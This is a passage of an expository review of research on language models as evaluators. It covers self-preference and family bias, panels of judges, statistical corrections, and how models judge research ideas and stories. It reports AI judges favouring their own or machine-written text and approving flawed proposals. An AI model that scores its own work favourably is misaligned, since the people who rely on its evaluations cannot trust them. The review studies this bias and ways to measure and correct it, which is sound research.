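Model A picks its own stories 14 points more often than Model B's. But Model B and the readers also pick A's stories more often than B's, so A's may well be better. Comparing how often the two models pick the same author's stories, within each column, removes the effect of this difference in quality. Model A picks A's stories 6 points more often than Model B does, and Model B picks B's stories 4 points more often than Model A does. The average, 5 points, is the estimate of self-preference.

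The two models pick machine-written stories 72.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent for the readers. If the readers' verdicts are the standard, the models favor machine text by 27.5 percentage points.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) first reported the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed. Five models served as both writers and judges, and each judge chose between a human description and a machine one. Żatuchin found that models picked their own descriptions only 1.9 points more often than expected, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may have been no self-preference. The preference for machine text was much larger. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people picked them 36 percent of the time.

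Tutone and colleagues describe their Llama judge's high scores for machine stories as self-preference, although the texts carried no information about their source. But a study with only one judge cannot distinguish self-preference from a preference for machine text in general.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own family, meaning models from the same developer and series. No judge saw its own answers, so any answers it judged from its own family came from another model. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

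| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge from the same family | 54.2% | 62.0% | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| With the other three judges, on average | 50.9% | 54.4% | 45.9% | 42.1% |
| Difference before rounding, in points | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each raised their own family's share by 7.6 points. Comparing the scores that one judge gave to different families would have made Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more than the average for the other families, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than that average. Taking human verdicts into account didn't reduce the family effect, although the two human raters agreed only moderately.

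The two studies may differ because the models wrote different kinds of text. Descriptions of one product from the same facts leave little room for different content, while answers to open questions can also reflect different opinions. Stories and research ideas are more like answers to open questions. The closest evidence on fiction comes from *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns feedback on stories. Two judges favoured feedback from their own model family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a third marked its own family's feedback down by 2.8.

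Awuni and colleagues' results also fit the familiarity explanation. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or part of one) in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. That doesn't show familiarity caused 61 percent of the bias, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be favoured. Recognition and familiarity may not be separate causes either, since a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is. To test familiarity directly, researchers would have to make texts more or less predictable without changing their quality.

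### Which remedies work

Using a judge from a model family that wrote none of the works prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers don't always do this. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B both to run their system for generating research proposals and to score the proposals. The system scored 14 percent higher than the best open-source rival, but family bias probably explains little of that lead because the rival also ran on Qwen. Family bias is a more serious concern for the system's 5 to 6 percent leads over systems running on Claude and GPT models. The team also checked its scores with other judges and with people.

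A judge from an unrelated family may still prefer machine text. All five judges in Żatuchin's data did, so replacing one with another would have made little difference to who won.

A panel of judges from different model families can reduce the effect of each judge's self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this on instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. A majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

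Panels are less useful when their members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the answer. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, k judges are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

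Kohli's panel of judges was 72.0 percent accurate, and its best member was 71.8 percent accurate. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Mikhailov and colleagues' panels didn't beat their best judge. But finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel is still a reasonable precaution when few labels are available.

A panel of judges can strengthen a bias they share. If three judges each independently pick the machine story 70 percent of the time, the majority will pick it 78 percent of the time.

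*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether disguising who wrote an answer makes a judge less likely to favour its own. Five models answered questions about long passages and judged the answers. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer or to prefer it when it was wrong. But when the judge first paraphrased the rival answer into its own style, its self-preference increased. Once both answers were in the same style, the judges seem to have chosen the one they agreed with.

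Using a model to judge its own output is a particular problem for research ideas. A model that wrongly expects a method to work may propose it and then, as a judge, approve it for the same reason, even if the proposal is paraphrased. Paraphrasing is also a poor remedy for stories, because it changes the prose that the judge is supposed to assess.

Precise criteria don't eliminate self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs would pass specific tests. For tests that a program failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say wrongly that the program would pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts overall, so this ratio compares quite rare mistakes. GPT-5 may also have misread the same problem both when writing the program and when judging it. In the study's tests on instructions, self-preference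 was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored each one separately.

Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned longer before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning once they compared the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers.

### Correcting the result for a biased judge

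If the size of a judge's bias is known, a formula can correct the overall result. The formula comes from a method Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge compares AI stories with human ones. Its sensitivity is how often it picks the AI story when readers prefer the AI story, and its specificity is how often it picks the human story when readers prefer that one. The judge's picks of AI stories then include some that readers agree with and some that they don't:

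observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Here the true rate is how often readers prefer the AI story. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge picks the AI story 70 percent of the time, and its sensitivity is 85 percent and its specificity 50 percent, the true rate is

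(0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57

Out of 100 pairs of one AI story and one human story, readers prefer the AI story in 57. The judge agrees in 85 percent of those, or about 48. Readers prefer the human story in the other 43, but the judge wrongly picks the AI story in half of those, or about 22. In total, the judge picks the AI story in about 70 of the 100 pairs.

### When the correction fails

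The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and any error in them distorts the result much more when the judge is weak. In the example, dividing by 0.35 almost triples an error in the observed rate. If sensitivity and specificity add to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

Suppose the sensitivity and specificity come from 200 pairs that readers have labelled, and the 70 percent comes from 1,000 other pairs. The 95 percent interval for the corrected rate is then roughly 38 to 76 percent. If the 200 pairs are a random sample of the same stories, the readers' labels alone would also give about 57 percent, with an interval of 50 to 64 percent. Adding the judge and correcting for its bias would therefore make the estimate less precise.

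The correction works better with a more accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs of comments, the model's sensitivity was 87 percent and its specificity 97 percent, so the formula divides by 0.84, which increases errors only slightly.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++. It starts with the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them:

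estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ is larger when the judge follows human verdicts more closely. If readers prefer the AI story in 57 percent of the labelled pairs, the judge picks it in 73 percent of the labelled pairs and 70 percent of the unlabelled pairs, and λ is 0.3, the estimate is 57 + 0.3 × (70 − 73), or about 56 percent. With the weak judge in the example, the interval would be only about 6 percent narrower than one based on the human verdicts alone.

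Evaluators can reuse a judge's sensitivity and specificity for a new model's stories, without collecting more labels, only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on those stories. Suppose the judge favors the new stories more, and its specificity falls from 50 to 40 percent. If it picks the AI story 70 percent of the time, readers actually prefer that story only 40 percent of the time. Using the old specificity would give an estimate of 57 percent, wrongly suggesting that most readers prefer the AI story. For the same reason, figures measured on short excerpts may not apply to whole stories.

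The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the judge in the example picked the AI story only 45 percent of the time, the corrected rate would be −14 percent, which would mean that either the sample is too small or the judge's behaviour has changed. The formula also can't correct a judge that never reports a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored automated customer transactions and reported no failures in one batch, so only human review could show how many it had missed.

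Even when the correction works, it corrects only the overall preference rate. It can show that readers prefer the AI story in about 57 percent of pairs, but not which of the judge's verdicts were wrong, so it doesn't help in choosing a single story to publish.

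## How well language models judge research ideas

A model that judges research ideas has to know the field well enough to tell which ideas are obvious, which are already published and which experiments couldn't work. Five studies from 2026 tested whether language models can do this. Nobody knows how most untried ideas would turn out, so the researchers compared the models' judgments with answers taken from published papers, conference reviews, journal rankings or experts' opinions.

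Most of the judges were models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, although several scored near chance on TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals.

### Questions from papers and questions from models

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions instead of full proposals, because a judge can assess a question without working out whether a method is feasible. They built a test, RQ-Bench, from 746 well-cited computer science papers. For each paper, language models identified the earlier studies that had influenced it most and the gaps in those studies that the paper tried to fill, then wrote down the questions it addressed. This produced 1,434 questions. Human checkers looked at 50 of them and confirmed that the papers addressed them.

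Six models then read the same earlier studies and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on three kinds of novelty:

- originality: whether the question goes beyond what the earlier studies already ask
- gap addressing: whether it targets an important gap in them
- non-obviousness: from 0 for the next experiment any reader would propose to 3 for an angle the studies don't hint at

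For each criterion, the team compared the best of a model's five questions with the one from the paper, and counted a win only if both judges scored the model's question higher. On non-obviousness, GPT-5.5 won 27.2 percent of the time when the judges scored each question separately, and 49.1 percent when they saw all six together. The rate rose mainly because there were fewer ties.

The judges compared five of the model's questions with one other question. If they had ranked all six at random, one of the model's five would have come first 83 percent of the time, so a win rate of 49 percent doesn't show that they preferred the model's questions.

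The comparison with human experts is stronger evidence. Two experts read 50 pairs of questions, each made up of the paper's question and the best of GPT-5.5's five. They decided which question in each pair was less obvious, without knowing the source of either.

| | Chose the paper's question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
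| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

One pair of research questions started from a paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the rule for kings that reach the opponent's side of the board. The other question, from a published paper, was how to use tree search, the kind of look-ahead AlphaZero relies on, to train language models to reason. Both experts chose the published question, but both LLM judges chose the one about shogi.

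The two experts agreed on 60 percent of the pairs. Both usually chose the paper's question, so they would have agreed on about 49 percent by chance, and their kappa was only about 0.2. An expert and an LLM judge agreed on 22 to 40 percent of the pairs, with kappas of about 0.05. The LLM judges had a different overall preference from the experts, and their choice on a particular pair was almost no help in predicting an expert's.

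The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. If the judges' own scores determined which of GPT-5.5's five questions was "best", the experts read the questions the judges liked most.

### The missing criterion

The experts said that many of the model's questions were too narrow and looked like small changes to an earlier paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the LLM judges score how closely each question depended on its source, from 0 for a question about a broader problem to 3 for one that directly tests or modifies the earlier paper's own method. On the same 50 pairs, Gemini rated the paper's question as less dependent on its source than the model's question 82 percent of the time, and DeepSeek did so 90 percent of the time. The judges could detect narrowness when prompted to score it, but it hadn't lowered their novelty scores.

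Embeddings didn't detect the problem. The published questions were on average slightly closer to the earlier studies than the models' questions were, although the experts found the published questions broader.

It is less clear that narrowness explains the experts' choices. The researchers report that the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched the first expert's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72 to 76 percent of pairs, which they treat as a strong correlation. But always choosing the paper's question would have matched that expert in 78 percent of pairs. The judges matched the second expert in 46 to 50 percent of pairs, while always choosing the paper's question would have matched in 56 percent.

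The models' questions may have been narrow partly because the models were told to be specific and to avoid themes from outside the studies provided, while the papers' authors could draw on anything they had read. When the team removed constraints from the prompt, Gemini rated its own questions as broad as the published ones. It also rated them less non-obvious than before (1.46, down from 1.81), which suggests that it had been treating detail as a sign of novelty. Two experts still preferred the published questions in 62 and 56 percent of pairs, so narrowness was probably only part of their objection.

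A rubric for research questions would still benefit from a separate criterion for scope. That criterion shouldn't simply reward breadth, because a question like "How does the mind work?" is very broad but doesn't help anyone plan an experiment.

### One sentence in the prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much a language model's verdict on novelty depends on details of the set-up. They used written reviews to label papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and ICLR accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its area. A paper counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and ICLR rejected the paper with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The models saw only the abstracts, without results. ICLR published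 the reviews after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

The team also paired each novel paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt, given only the research area. Nobody had reviewed these ideas, so the team assumed that each was less novel than the paper. A computer science professor checked this assumption by comparing 30 pairs without being told which idea came from the paper. The professor chose the paper in all 30, including 25 where Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to choose it. This supports the assumption, but it is one person's opinion, and the professor might have recognised the machine-written ideas and marked them down for that.

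Six GPT and Claude models judged the pairs, and the team changed one part of the set-up at a time. In the standard prompt, the team defined novelty and warned the judges not to give credit for stringing together known methods. Three shorter prompts had no definition and differed only in the wording of the question. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the paper over the generated idea, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

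| Judge | Which is more novel? (with definition) | Which did reviewers judge novel? | Which is novel? | Which did reviewers judge more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |

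GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below chance without the sentence saying that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. The drop is 52.6 points if ties count as wrong. Deleting the sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. This finding doesn't depend on the assumption about the generated ideas, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. Even asking which idea reviewers had judged "more novel" instead of "novel" lowered its accuracy by 32 points.

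The writing style of the ideas doesn't seem to explain this. When the team rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, deleting the sentence affected GPT-5.4 even more.

The sentence may help because it prompts the model for the reviewers' opinion, which is what the labels record. A model could predict what ICLR reviewers tend to like without being any better at recognising a new idea. It could also score 100 percent on these pairs by spotting the machine-written idea, since a person wrote every novel one.

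Spotting machine writing doesn't help a judge when humans wrote both papers in a pair. On those pairs, with ties counted as wrong, the sentence changed GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by 21. Testing the judges only on human papers would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look steadier, which is badly wrong for generated ideas.

The standard prompt's warning about trivial combinations also helped more with generated ideas. Removing it lowered every judge's results on them by 5 to 13 points, but hardly changed most judges' results on pairs of human papers. This fits the earlier finding that models propose combining existing approaches far more often than published papers do.

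Developers often use a novelty judge to find out which of two systems has better ideas. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, ideas from Opus 4.5 beat ideas from Sonnet 4.5 in 38 percent of pairs under the standard prompt and 67 percent under the prompt about what reviewers judged novel. A developer could reasonably choose either prompt, and so could report either system as better. With the GPT judges, win rates changed by at most 7 percentage points. Reporting the result under several reasonable prompts would show readers whether it depends on the wording.

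### Searching the literature and reasoning for longer

A literature search should help a judge that misses earlier work. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges the abstracts of five related papers for each idea. This raised accuracy on pairs with generated ideas by up to 16 points for some judges but made no clear difference for others.

To see why, the team read ten cases that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without the abstracts but wrongly with them. In some, GPT-5.4 found each part of an idea in a different paper and dismissed the combination, which the reviewers had praised. In others, none of the five papers contained the whole idea, so GPT-5.4 called it novel. One of these was a generated proposal to model taste and smell using pictures, text, sound and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 had correctly called it a broad mixture of known components. GPT-5.4 probably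 made this mistake partly because it was asked to judge novelty in relation to the papers provided.

A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search the web without limit, but it scored 11 points lower and cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6, which had only the five abstracts.

These scores are macro-F1, which is useful when a judge sorts works into categories. For each category, precision is the share of the judge's picks that belong there, and recall is the share of the works belonging there that the judge picked. The F1 score combines them:

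F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all categories. The next table uses it to compare ordinary prompts with two systems built to check novelty, all running on Opus 4.6. They judged 308 ideas one at a time, half from papers and half generated.

| Method | Macro-F1 (out of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, low reasoning effort | 85.4 | $2.59 |
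| Ordinary prompt, high reasoning effort | 88.9 | $14.74 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 64.2 | $30.66 |
| The AI Scientist's novelty check | 77.2 | $82.05 |

The Idea Novelty Checker may have done badly partly because it defines novelty so broadly, while this test counts an idea as novel only if it is novel enough for a leading conference. Its F1 was 73 for novel ideas and 56 for the others, as one would expect if it classified too many ideas as novel.

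High reasoning effort improved Opus 4.6's score by 3.5 points here. Across all the judges and tests, switching from high to low effort lowered scores by at most 7 points, and a few judges did better with less reasoning.

### Good reasons and wrong scores

A judge may give sensible reasons for an unreliable score. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, checked reasons and scores separately with a test called RINoBench. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. They kept papers whose scores differed by no more than one point, averaged each paper's scores, and sorted the averages into five levels, from "not novel" to "highly innovative and novel". They used a language model to summarise each paper as a problem, an objective and an approach, and to merge the reviewers' reasons into one explanation.

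Seven models scored 277 of these ideas from 1 to 5. For each idea, they had the rubric and, on average, about 25 abstracts of related papers. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. The models mostly gave scores of 3 and 4, and none gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas whose correct score was 1.

The models' scores were off by about one point on average. Most of the ideas belong in the middle of the scale, so giving every idea a 3 would be off by an average of 0.86 points, less than the 0.93 of the two best models. Schopf and Färber consider the models' error relatively low, but it isn't low for this set of ideas. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5, slightly higher than GPT-5's. By these two measures, the models had no useful ability to predict the scores.

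The models' explanations looked much better. GPT-5 mentioned roughly 90 percent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 percent of their points about what was new, and it rarely made anything up.

One reason for this mismatch is that GPT-5 also made many points the reviewers hadn't, adding 1.2 valid ones for every point they had made about known work. A list that long will probably include the reviewers' reasons, but it doesn't show which points should decide the score. Two people can agree that an idea joins two known methods in a new setting but disagree about whether that is a minor variation or a clever step.

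The test also made the reasons easy to find, because the researchers removed ideas whose reviews contained arguments they couldn't trace to the summary or the related abstracts. The scores were harder to match because the ICLR reviewers had never seen the five-level rubric. The researchers created its levels afterwards from their average scores, so a model that followed the descriptions exactly might still disagree with the labels.

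### Approving flawed plans

A new idea is of little use if the proposed experiment can't test it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether models can spot such flaws before anyone runs the experiment. They took papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and kept those whose reviewers agreed on whether the work was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, without the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

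Twelve models judged the proposals with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict one told the model to reject a proposal unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The last column of the table shows how well each judge distinguished the two groups. A perfect judge would score 100, and one that ignored the proposals would score about 0.

| Judge and prompt | Approved sound proposals | Approved unsound proposals | Difference in points |
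|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 |

With the standard prompt, the models approved nearly three-quarters of the unsound proposals. On average, the strict prompt made them reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, without helping them tell the two apart. But the effect varied widely between models. Opus 4.6 became a considerably better judge, while GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. A prompt that works well with one model therefore has to be tested again with another.

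The ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper, so disappointing results may have led them to give a lower score for soundness than they would have given the plan alone. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan only. Among these 327, the models approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that the researchers called unsound and 65.3 percent of those that the ICLR reviewers had found unsound, so the result hardly depends on whose judgments are used.

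The published percentages imply that the researchers themselves agreed with the ICLR reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53. They approved 58 percent of the proposals that the reviewers had found sound and only 8 percent of the others, a difference of 50 points. With the standard prompt, the models' average difference on these proposals was 18 points, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 38. So people could see many flaws that the models missed. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the 50-point figure is approximate. The researchers were also much harsher than the reviewers, perhaps because the full papers had answered some of the doubts that the proposals raised.

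The models do notice very serious flaws. When the team changed the experiments in 100 sound proposals so that they clearly didn't fit the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. Its mistakes on the real proposals must mostly concern subtler problems, such as a weak comparison method or a measure that doesn't quite capture the claim.

A literature search didn't help much here either. ScholarEval, a system that compares ideas with earlier papers, approved almost everything at its lower cut-offs. At a higher cut-off, it approved 73 percent of the sound proposals and 66 percent of the unsound ones, counting only the proposals for which it gave the fullest results.

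### Training a judge on journal decisions

If changing the prompt mostly makes a model's judgments more or less generous, the model may lack knowledge that is hard to put in a prompt, such as what a field considers important. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tried to teach models this knowledge from publication records. They sorted journals in each of eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They turned published papers into short pitches that gave the research question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Then they fine-tuned models to predict each paper's journal tier from its pitch.

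The main test used 120 pitches in management, 30 from each tier, all from papers published after June 2025. A judge guessing at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |

Qwen3-4B is very small by current standards, so training evidently matters more than model size for this task. Its accuracy on the 120 pitches has a 95 percent interval of about 50 to 68 percent, well above the untrained models' average. In the other seven fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology, but there were no human experts to compare it with.

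The trained models were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so an editor could let the model sort the high-confidence pitches and read the rest. Training the models to reason before answering worked less well than training them directly on the tiers. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was no more accurate with high reasoning effort than when it answered immediately.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. The 48 editors and board members provided only about three ratings per pitch, and people in the study hardly agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05. By the formula for averaged ratings, three judges who agree that little have a combined reliability of about 0.14. The vote therefore reflects the judgment of a very small panel, and a larger one might do much better. The model had also been trained on 4,479 labelled pitches in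 exactly this format, while the experts had no such practice. Showing the experts a few hundred pitches with the answers before the test would have made the comparison fairer.

### What journal decisions teach

A journal's tier reflects many things besides the quality of an idea. A paper may reach a leading journal because its data are unusually good, because the authors spent years revising it, or because they were ambitious enough to submit it there. The pitches leave out most of this information, so the model can only learn which kinds of questions and theories tend to appear in which journals.

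Some of what these models learn is what people mean by taste. If the best management journals favour papers that change how people think about a theory, a model can learn to rate such papers highly without anyone writing the rule down. But some of it may be topic. If a field's top journals publish more on one subject than its lower-ranked journals do, a model can score well by recognising the subject. Gong and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues, partly because three different models found roughly the same fields easy and the same fields hard. That isn't strong evidence, because models trained on the same labels can all learn the same shortcut. A more direct test would compare papers on one narrow topic from journals of different tiers.

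The records also leave out unpublished ideas. Even the lowest tier in the training data consists of papers that an editor accepted, so the model was trained on no examples of ideas too weak to publish. A judge of machine-written proposals would need to recognise many such ideas.

The most serious problem is that a model trained on past decisions learns what a field used to like, so it may give an original idea a low score simply because the leading journals have never printed anything similar. The researchers treat a journal's tier as a stand-in for the field's judgement and don't claim that it measures true quality. Such a model could help an author choose where to submit a paper, but letting it decide which unusual projects to fund would be risky.

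### How the choice of right answer changes the result

The studies found that language models not trained for the task are too generous when they judge ideas one at a time. The models avoided the lowest score in RINoBench, approved most of the unsound plans in SoundnessBench, and placed too many pitches in the better tiers in Gong and colleagues' study. The pattern holds whether the labels come from reviewers, independent researchers or journal rankings, so a flaw in one set of labels is unlikely to explain it. However, the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because three of the five took their labels from ICLR reviews and would all be wrong if those reviewers shared a blind spot.

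The accuracy figures can't be compared across the studies because the tasks differ. Opus 4.6 was right on every pair with one of Sternlicht and colleagues' prompts, but it only had to prefer one of the most highly rated papers to an idea that a model had produced in a single attempt. In SoundnessBench, where it had to find a flaw in a real research plan without a better plan to compare it with, it approved 72 percent of the unsound plans with the standard prompt.

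Differences in setup also explain why the judges seemed to favour machine-written questions in RQ-Bench but mostly chose the human idea with Sternlicht and colleagues' standard prompt. RQ-Bench compared the published question with the best of five attempts by GPT-5.5. Sternlicht and colleagues compared outstanding papers with single attempts by an older model, and their prompt warned the judges about a common weakness of machine ideas. Neither result shows how often judges prefer machine ideas in general.

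The choice of labels also affects how much a literature search appears to help. Finding the right papers greatly helped Shahid and colleagues' system recognise ideas already known to be unoriginal. It helped much less when the labels came from reviewers' opinions of originality, because a reviewer may admire a new combination even when every part of it has already been published. A search can show whether someone has already done the work, but not whether specialists will find the idea interesting.

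Anyone building a judge should therefore collect labels from people who make the same decision as the judge, using the same information. For example, a funder deciding which experiments to pay for should ask experts who have read only the plan, because an experiment is easier to judge once the results are known.

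## How well language models judge stories

Studies of how closely language models match readers' opinions of stories report anything from almost no agreement to about 90 percent. Those opinions are the only standard researchers have for checking a judge of stories, whereas they can check a judge of research ideas against earlier papers.

### A judge that gave almost everything a 5

Some of the lowest figures come from Tutone and colleagues, who compared one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with 115 readers. They randomly sampled 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to one another's prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words for other prompts from the forum. The researchers did not tell the readers or the judge who had written each story. The table shows the average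 scores out of 5.

| Criterion | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (a personal voice) | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
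| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups. The machine stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration, and with 11 comparisons the authenticity result could well be due to chance.

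The judge scored the machine stories statistically significantly higher on all 11 criteria. On overall creativity, its gap of 0.10 points was about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap was significant only because its scores hardly varied, and the scale's upper limit may have made the gap smaller. The judge's preference for machine stories was clearer on novelty, where it scored them 0.70 points higher, compared with 0.15 for readers.

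Besides overrating machine stories, the judge gave human stories scores that correlated only weakly with the readers' scores. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from the readers'. Readers gave high creativity scores to stories they found novel, original, surprising and valuable. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores.

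Formulas did no better. The Creativity Index had a Spearman correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity scores, and no more than 0.11 with any other criterion. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between elaboration and a measure of repetitive grammar. That measure is how much a compression program can shrink a text after each word is replaced with its part of speech. Longer texts tend to compress better and contain more detail, so length may explain the correlation.

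The set-up may have affected the results. The human writers were amateurs, so the readers' near-equal scores don't show how the models compare with skilled authors. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories for those who preferred Italian. Readers who used the translations were judging human plots in a model's wording, which could hide differences in style. Tutone and colleagues also used only one model as a judge. They chose it, a 2024 model, because it is openly available and they had limited computing power.

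### Predicting votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from the same forum, but with votes instead of ratings. Reddit users upvote stories they like, so their existing votes provide a comparison between two stories written for the same prompt. The judge has to pick the story with more votes.

Raw vote counts can mislead, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The team therefore kept only pairs in which the later story had at least 25 percent more votes than the earlier one. Each story also needed at least ten upvotes. The longer story won 65 percent of these pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years.

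| Judge | Picked the story with more votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| Best model trained to score each story | 78% |
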